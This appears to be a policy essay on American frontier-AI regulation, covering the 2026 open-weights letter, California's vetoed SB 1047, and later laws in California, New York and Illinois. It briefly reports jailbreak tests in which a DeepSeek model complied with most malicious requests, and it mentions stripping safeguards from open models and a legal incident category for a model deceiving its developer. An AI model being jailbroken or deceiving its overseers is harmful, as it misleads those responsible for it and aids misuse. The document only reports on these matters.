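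On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full. They wrote that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They conceded that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates its own dangers. They asked the government to fund shared resources for AI development and to avoid "premature restrictions".

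Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signatories at the launch, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and by 3 August the total had passed 270. The list also includes Nvidia, Amazon, Mistral, Mozilla and SpaceX. Anthropic is the most conspicuous absence. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models prompted the debate, are also missing, which is unsurprising because the letter is about American leadership. The signatories are organisations rather than individuals, and none is a university, so the list doesn't show what researchers think.

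Axios suggests that a company's source of income helps to predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, while Anthropic earns money by selling access to models that only it controls. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well, since both signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models. But they gave up little by signing, because the letter didn't commit any signatory to publishing a model. It also opposed restrictions without saying what evidence would make one timely rather than premature.

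Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never called for one, and that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, ideally worldwide.

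Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disputed its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Neither side has good enough evidence for a general claim about whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can help defenders against hackers, but it doesn't show whether one would help against biological viruses.

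His testing rule nominally treats open and closed models alike, but would probably burden open developers more. If a closed model fails, the company can add a filter and monitor use more closely. An open developer has to build the protection into the weights, where it may not last, or keep them private. A fair test would therefore have to measure each model's risk in the form people will be able to use, and open models would fail more often.

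### A proposed trade

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that American AI companies receive antitrust protection from Congress in exchange for publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models.

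The institute's main concern is China's lead in open models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-model downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. The institute also cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. In the same tests, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open models are not inherently insecure. But such tests don't measure what people can turn the models into after release.

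The proposal usefully combines openness with safety testing, which public debate tends to present as alternatives. But a published model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and not so good that it gave away the company's most valuable work. The institute concedes that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow. A company could also decline the antitrust protection and publish nothing, so the plan depends on how much companies want that protection.

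By late 2026 the administration was trying to support American open models while discouraging Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official on 24 November describing "strong support" for open weights as long-standing policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting the models.

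The two sides are closer on some points than their public quarrel suggests. Huang spoke to members of the House in a private session on 1 December and also submitted a written statement. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* quotes him as wanting "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models. Amodei had asked for much the same in July, but he wanted the law to require it.

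## How did California's SB 1047 split the field, and did the split cause the veto?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Some of the best-known AI researchers had campaigned on opposite sides. Their disagreement gave the bill's opponents respectable arguments and a famous researcher to quote, but no public record shows that it changed Newsom's decision.

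### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model by training it further on new data took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations might therefore have cost too little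 to be covered.

The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

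Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that described its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. It also had to send the state attorney general a yearly compliance statement and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

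Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, said it mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a fair description of most of the text, but the bill also banned unreasonably risky releases, which could have kept a finished model off the market.

No agency had to approve a model in advance. The attorney general could sue a developer for damages or ask a court to order it to comply. Fines applied only to violations that had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, 30%. For a model just over the threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

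Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that American tort law already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products don't harm people. In their view, the bill mostly clarified that duty. Its main addition was to let the state act against a company that refused to test its models, without waiting for someone to get hurt.

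### What the August amendments changed

Until mid-August, the bill was much tougher. It would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to supervise developers. It would also have required them to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe, and to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, offering to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods. Even its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting, had proved full of ambiguities the first time the company applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the state to hold companies liable after a catastrophe instead of fining them beforehand for a plan that officials thought inadequate. Wiener's amendments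 of 15 August made many of the changes it requested.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main tasks to an existing agency, with a nine-member board to approve the rules |
| End fines for inadequate safety plans where no harm has occurred | Limited fines to actual harm and imminent threats, but kept court orders before any harm |
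| Let the quality of a safety plan count in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Adopted this |
| Drop criminal penalties for perjury | Dropped them |
| Drop rules on the pricing of computing and AI models | Dropped them |
| Set a clear cost threshold for fine-tuned models | Set it at $10 million |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | Kept 72 hours |
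| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept it |

Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, because nobody can foresee everything a model might do. The $10 million threshold protected people who build on open models, and no agency could lower it. Other changes addressed complaints about bureaucracy and about punishing companies too early.

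*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. But in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote that the new text was halfway between the original and what Anthropic had wanted, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that some advocates of regulation now considered the bill too weak.

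The concessions did little to reduce the opposition. OpenAI formally came out against the bill six days after the amendments, and the members of Congress who had criticised it acknowledged the improvements but still opposed it.

### Who took which side

The best-known members of the safety camp supported the bill. On 7 August, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation", since it required no licence and imposed no strict liability. The four professors thought that catastrophic risks might emerge within years. They dismissed the fear that companies would leave the state, because the bill would apply to any company doing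 business in California, wherever it was based. Hinton later called for legislation with "real teeth", which is in some tension with the letter's description of the bill as "remarkably light-touch".

Prominent members of the open-model camp opposed SB 1047. Andrew Ng told Fortune in July that the bill was not among the sensible proposals for AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, claimed without survey evidence that most AI scientists agreed with him. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published an article against the bill on 6 August. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* also names Ion Stoica of Berkeley among the academic opponents and quotes Wiener admitting, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

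The companies that the bill would have covered were also divided. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and according to ThePrint, Meta warned that the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI. OpenAI (2024) argued that Washington should regulate frontier models because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, but it was willing to leave hiring bias and deepfakes to the states. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision". This was nearly right, since OpenAI didn't argue that any particular test or safeguard was unworkable, though it did object to letting the attorney general and a state board oversee these national security risks.

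Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, endorsed the bill on 26 August, though KQED quotes him calling the decision "a tough call". On 9 September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign it. Those at OpenAI, Google and Meta were publicly contradicting their employers, which gives their signatures some weight. But the signatories were a tiny share of the companies' staff, and those from Anthropic and xAI were not taking the same risk.

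Amodei attributed the experts' disagreement to the speed of AI progress, which meant that California needed rules soon but also that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Researchers could accept both points and still disagree about the bill, depending on whether they feared late rules or bad rules more.

### Li's article and Bengio's reply

Li (2024) made the most influential case against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*. Bengio replied in the same magazine on 15 August. The table compares their claims with the final text, although Li was writing about the version before the amendments.

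| Li's claim | Bengio's reply | What the final text provided |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer is liable for other people's misuse and can't predict every use | Safety rules are normal for dangerous products, and these are light | Liability was possible, but only for critical harm that the model caused or materially enabled, and only if the developer had not taken reasonable care |
| Every model above the threshold needs a "kill switch", which will devastate open source | The duty covers only models under the developer's control | The same limit that Bengio described |
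| The bill will cripple academic research | Only models costing over $100 million are covered | No duties for models below that cost |
| The bill ignores bias and deepfakes | No direct reply | Neither counted as critical harm |
| The threshold is arbitrary | It spares start-ups and smaller companies | Both the cost and the computing power had to exceed the threshold |

Li's claim about the kill switch was her most important and her least accurate. The bill made an exception for models outside the developer's control, so nobody would have had to build a switch that worked on other people's downloaded copies. That exception was almost certainly in the version Li criticised, because Bengio described it on the morning of the amendments and Calvin does not list it among them. The bill did separately require operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer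 who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have cut off a big company running an open model on rented machines, but not a student with a laptop.

Her wider concern about open weights had more merit than that mistake suggests. The bill required developers to consider what others might do to their models, including removing the safeguards, and barred them from releasing a model if the resulting risk was unreasonable. Bengio acknowledged that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for much more advanced open models, and gave the example of an open model that people were already using to generate child pornography. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open-source developers but still left them a significant burden.

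Li was right that a developer might have to pay for harm that somebody else did with its model, but the developer did not need to predict every use. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, made this point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open reply to her. He noted that the bill dealt only with specific, very serious harms and that companies had already voluntarily promised many of its precautions. Li's objection was stronger when she wrote it, because the bill then required "reasonable assurance", a vaguer and apparently stricter standard than "reasonable care".

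Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but feared that they might cross it if governments invested heavily in university research. Her prediction of a "death knell" for academic AI therefore depended mainly on companies ceasing to publish the models that academics study. That could have happened, but she gave no evidence of how likely it was. She was right that the bill left out bias and deepfakes, but the omission was deliberate, and legislators were addressing those problems in other bills.

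Bengio (2024) was also too generous in parts of *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He described the bill as relying on developers' own assessments of risk, but it added yearly outside audits, with binding rules for the auditors. He also argued that the bill matched promises companies had already made, but those promises carried no fines. Still, his reply follows the bill's text more closely than Li's article does, especially on shutdown.

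The magazine disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article. But Lovely writes in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that the magazine did not tell readers Li had founded an AI start-up with money from Marc Andreessen's investment firm.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate had first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9. These final totals differ slightly from the 49 to 15 and 29 to 9 that Wiener's office announced, probably because members can add or change votes afterwards. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of each house. In the Assembly that is 54 votes, six more than the bill received, so the bill's fate depended largely on the governor.

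Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

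The bill's text gives some support to Newsom's point about small models. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million training-cost threshold, so only a new law could have covered a dangerous model that cost less to train. But the veto left large models without the bill's rules too, and Newsom could have signed the bill and asked the legislature to add small models later.

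Newsom's argument about use is weaker. A general-purpose model can both draft emails and help plan a cyberattack, and its developer may not know which customers will do which. A law that applied only to hospitals, banks and other sensitive settings would do little about an attacker who uses a chatbot at home. Newsom's approach is better suited to errors and discrimination in important decisions, the ethics camp's main concerns, than to the harms that Wiener's bill addressed.

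Newsom also rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought the state should not regulate risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He did not mention kill switches, open weights or academic research. Kohler and Klaus argue that opponents of regulation should say how severe, likely and near they think the harms are. Newsom did not do this or say what evidence would have persuaded him to sign.

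### How the experts' arguments reached politicians

Disagreement among experts can cause a decision or merely justify it. A governor with no firm view might see famous scientists contradict each other, conclude that nobody knows enough to legislate, and veto the bill. Another might already have decided to veto it to protect an important industry, and then quote scientists who opposed the bill. Both could sign the same veto message, so the message alone cannot show whether the disagreement caused the veto.

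The argument in Li's article is the easiest to trace. Three days after the article appeared, the California Chamber of Commerce used it in its campaign against the bill (CalChamber 2024). On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. A day later Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Lovely notes that the members' letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li prominently. OpenAI, which the bill would have regulated, in turn cited Pelosi and the other members when it announced its opposition, so Li's argument indirectly became part of its case.

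This shows that politicians used Li's argument, but some had reasons of their own. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener a critical letter the day after Li's article appeared. The letter does not cite Li (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren thought that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, in favour of hypothetical ones. She cited the study of open models by Kapoor and colleagues to support her claim that there was little evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. That study had found the research on misuse incomplete, which leaves the risk uncertain and does not show that the models are safe.

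The clearest use of expert division as an argument against the bill came on 19 August, when Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly, copying Newsom. They cited "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" over its scope and definitions, as well as undeveloped tests and standards, and concluded that there was no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law.

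Their evidence for it was a 2020 paper on the concept of AI safety and a later one that disputed claims of sudden new abilities in language models, not the quarrel between Li and Bengio. Elsewhere they cited Mozilla's letter on openness and testimony by Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper. The bill's opponents in Congress therefore drew on both the ethics camp and the open-model camp, including people who wanted strict regulation of another kind.

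The letter evidently did not persuade Rivas. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists him among the 48 Assembly members who voted for the bill nine days later. Majorities in both houses voted for it after a summer of public argument between researchers, so the division did not stop the bill from passing the legislature. The division may have lost the bill some votes, since opposition in the Senate grew from one member to nine even though the amendments had made the bill milder. But companies and members of Congress had also stepped up their campaigns over the summer, and we can't tell from the vote totals how much each of these mattered.

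### Did the division change Newsom's mind?

The evidence on whether the split influenced Newsom is mixed. At a technology conference on 17 September, he said he worried that the bill might have a chilling effect on open-source developers. He also contrasted AI's demonstrable risks with its hypothetical ones, much as Lofgren had. So he had heard some of the researchers' arguments against the bill before he decided. In his veto message he called the question of thresholds "key to the debate", but he named no researcher and did not cite the experts' disagreement as a reason. Fortune reports that on the day of the veto he chose Li to lead a group of experts who would propose new rules. He evidently trusted her judgement, although he may have trusted it because she agreed with a decision he had already made.

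At least four other explanations fit much of the same record.

Industry lobbying is the most obvious explanation for the veto. The technology industry campaigned hard against the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto before the legislature had finished voting. Newsom began his reasoning by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Lobbyists had failed to persuade a majority in either house, but they needed only the governor to block the bill. However, the industry was divided, since Anthropic leaned towards the bill and Musk backed it. Newsom also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so he did not oppose all AI regulation.

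Pressure from Democrats in Congress is also a plausible cause of the veto. A request from Pelosi, long one of the most powerful Democrats in the country, gave Newsom political cover within his party. But he explicitly rejected her colleagues' argument that California should leave AI regulation to Washington. Fortune cites a Politico report that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter for it. Pelosi denied that elections had anything to do with her position on the bill, and no public evidence contradicts her.

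Many people expected Newsom to run for president, and a candidate from California benefits from wealthy technology donors and a strong state economy. But no known document connects the veto to presidential ambitions. If, as the bill's sponsors said, a large majority of Californians supported it, signing it might also have helped him.

Finally, the bill had real flaws. Kohler and Klaus think it attracted so much hostility partly because the early version contained unnecessary provisions, such as the perjury penalties, and unfamiliar legal language that seemed to threaten open models. Amodei told Newsom that the bill's supporters had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. These flaws explain much of the opposition but less of the veto, because the amendments had already removed several of the unnecessary provisions. Newsom's stated objection to size thresholds also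 seems not to have been decisive, since a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Internal memos, drafts of the veto message or testimony from Newsom's staff could show which of these explanations mattered most, but none appears to be public. Without them, the best available test is to imagine the same summer without the researchers who opposed the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the business lobbies would still have fought it, and California would still have depended on their industry. Newsom could well have vetoed it anyway. But he and the Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill would have had little except the companies' claims to cite against Hinton and Bengio, which would have made a veto harder to justify to voters who distrust the companies.

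## Why did later state laws pass where SB 1047 failed?

After vetoing SB 1047, Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, whose article politicians had quoted when opposing the bill. The group's report gave legislators measures that both supporters and opponents of the bill could accept, mainly published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws based on such measures. These laws require less of companies than SB 1047 would have, and none directly forbids the release of a dangerous model.

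### The experts' report

Li's co-leads were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025. The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had written to Newsom in favour of SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, also reviewed it, and Deborah Raji, known for her work on present harms, helped to write it. Reviewing the draft didn't imply endorsing it, but the accelerationists were the only camp with no obvious representative among the writers and reviewers.

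The group had to decide what counts as evidence, because members of Congress had attacked SB 1047 for lacking any. Bommasani and colleagues rejected the idea that lawmakers must wait for observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They accepted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence. Their historical examples included tobacco and oil companies, which publicly played down dangers that their own research had revealed. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies are more open than those companies were. Others complained that the historical cases showed policy successes and left out failures. This complaint has some merit, since cases of needless or harmful regulation would have supported the opposing view.

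The report also included points that sceptics of SB 1047 had made. Bommasani and colleagues recommended judging models by marginal risk, the danger they add beyond that of existing technology. They described the evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear, and noted that some experts thought these risks were decades away while others expected serious harm within months.

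The report recommended rules that would produce more evidence, rather than trying to settle that disagreement. Companies would disclose how they test and secure their models and would report serious incidents, while users could report incidents voluntarily. The law would protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who look for flaws. Both sceptical and worried researchers can support such rules, since sceptics can expect the reports to show little and the others can hope for an early warning. The report took no position on any particular bill and did not propose licences or shutdown powers, the measures on which agreement would have been hardest.

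### California's SB 53

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how, a month after the report appeared, Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, around its findings. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment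 of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who disclose catastrophic dangers, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents.

Several details weaken these duties. A company writes its own plan and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Only the large developers face the fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but couldn't be fined under it. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if the event qualifies in another way, for instance because the model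 deceived its developer and clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 isn't known to have injured anyone, so an incident of that kind might not have to be reported.

The revenue threshold departs from the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues warned against generic tests of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They preferred training compute as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. SB 53 also filters first by compute, but then by revenue, which is a weak indicator of a model's danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few sales would escape the heavier duties.

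Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (meetrajeshwar, 2025), a blogger's repost of a news report, describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies such as OpenAI and Meta.

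Famous researchers do not seem to have quarrelled publicly over Wiener's later bill as they did over SB 1047. Opponents could hardly cite Li against it, because it drew on her own group's report. Ng had opposed SB 1047, but *California Reframes AI Regulations*, from his company DeepLearning.AI, described the report's principles as "intended to balance AI innovation with careful governance". To get this calmer reception, Wiener dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and the checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power.

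### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill, and AI interests later spent heavily in Bores's race for Congress. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it originally used the same computing power and cost thresholds as SB 1047.

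Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the text now follows California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a $500 million revenue test replaced the test of computing costs and that the penalties fell. Hochul's signing announcement put the new maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the agreed version while asking for a federal law.

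New York kept some provisions that are stricter than California's. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an AI-written article, gives the deadline for incident reports as 72 hours. More importantly, the Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write and enforce rules under the act, so New York can tighten some requirements without passing another law. But the act has no whistleblower protection.

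Hochul also addressed a problem specific to open-weight models. Her approval memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer reporting an incident with a model that outsiders have modified explain the limits of what it knows. The state gives up little by allowing this, since the developer couldn't provide the missing information anyway.

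### Illinois requires audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Like the other two laws, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it also makes them pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

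Illinois and California's SB 53 both require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine presents this channel as making the Illinois whistleblower rules stronger than California's, but the new requirement in the Illinois law is the audit.

The Illinois audit bill met surprisingly little resistance, passing 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to AnIntent, which cites NBC News. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, while trade groups warned about liability, unsettled standards and harm to open-source work. Researchers do not seem to have run a prominent public campaign on either side. The legislature passed the bill in May, so the Hugging Face break-in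 in July cannot explain the result.

The supporters stopped demanding that the state set the safety standard. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

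### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which requires AI companies to undergo audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity. Nor may they assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client company for the subject of the audit.

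SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. A California Assembly committee analysis describes them as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. Companies have a reason to hire an auditor because, under one of the two laws, an audit can help reduce their liability for harm.

The Assembly analysis names Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813 and lists various AI safety groups in favour and technology trade associations against. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready. Some comments on the experts' report had raised similar worries, calling the evaluation of AI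 models an immature field. SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in a statement from his office that the law "codifies one of the primary recommendations" of the governor's panel. The panel did recommend independent evaluation, but it did not specify this system of approved auditors.

Making audits voluntary avoided a direct fight with AI developers, but it also lets a company with something to hide decline to be audited.

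| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE as amended (New York, 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Follows SB 53 | Frontier developers; audits above $500 million in revenue | Auditors of AI systems |
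| Safety plan | Publish and follow one; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | No duty |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | No duty |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | Voluntary, by registered auditors |
| Liability | State could sue for damages | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm | State enforcement only | An audit can reduce liability |
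| Shutdown | Required for models under the developer's control | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Penalties | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Unregistered auditors may not do covered audits |
| Open weights | Developer must consider what others might do to the model | No exemption; security duty covers only unreleased weights | Reports may admit ignorance about modified versions | No general exemption | No rule on releasing weights |

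### Workable law, or what companies already did?

The best argument for the compromise is that SB 53 has applied since January 2026, whereas SB 1047 never became law. A developer could quietly abandon a voluntary promise, but under SB 53 a large developer in California risks a fine if it breaks its published safety plan, and it must explain any important change to the plan. The law also prohibits misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. These duties matter most for companies that would otherwise publish little.

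The compromise also spread to New York and Illinois. Both states borrowed from California, so a developer can meet most of their requirements with the same documents. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws together "essentially a national framework". The second description seems closer for safety plans, since a company can write one plan that satisfies the strictest state.

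The best evidence that SB 53 required little comes from the legislature. In the law's findings, it wrote that the major AI developers "have already voluntarily established" the publication of safety plans as an industry best practice. It added that not all developers' reports were consistent or sufficient, so the law was more than a formality, but it mostly required companies to do properly what the leading ones already claimed to do.

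SB 53's fines are also small. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been at least ten times as high. But SB 53's fines are easier to impose, because the state does not have to wait for harm or an imminent threat.

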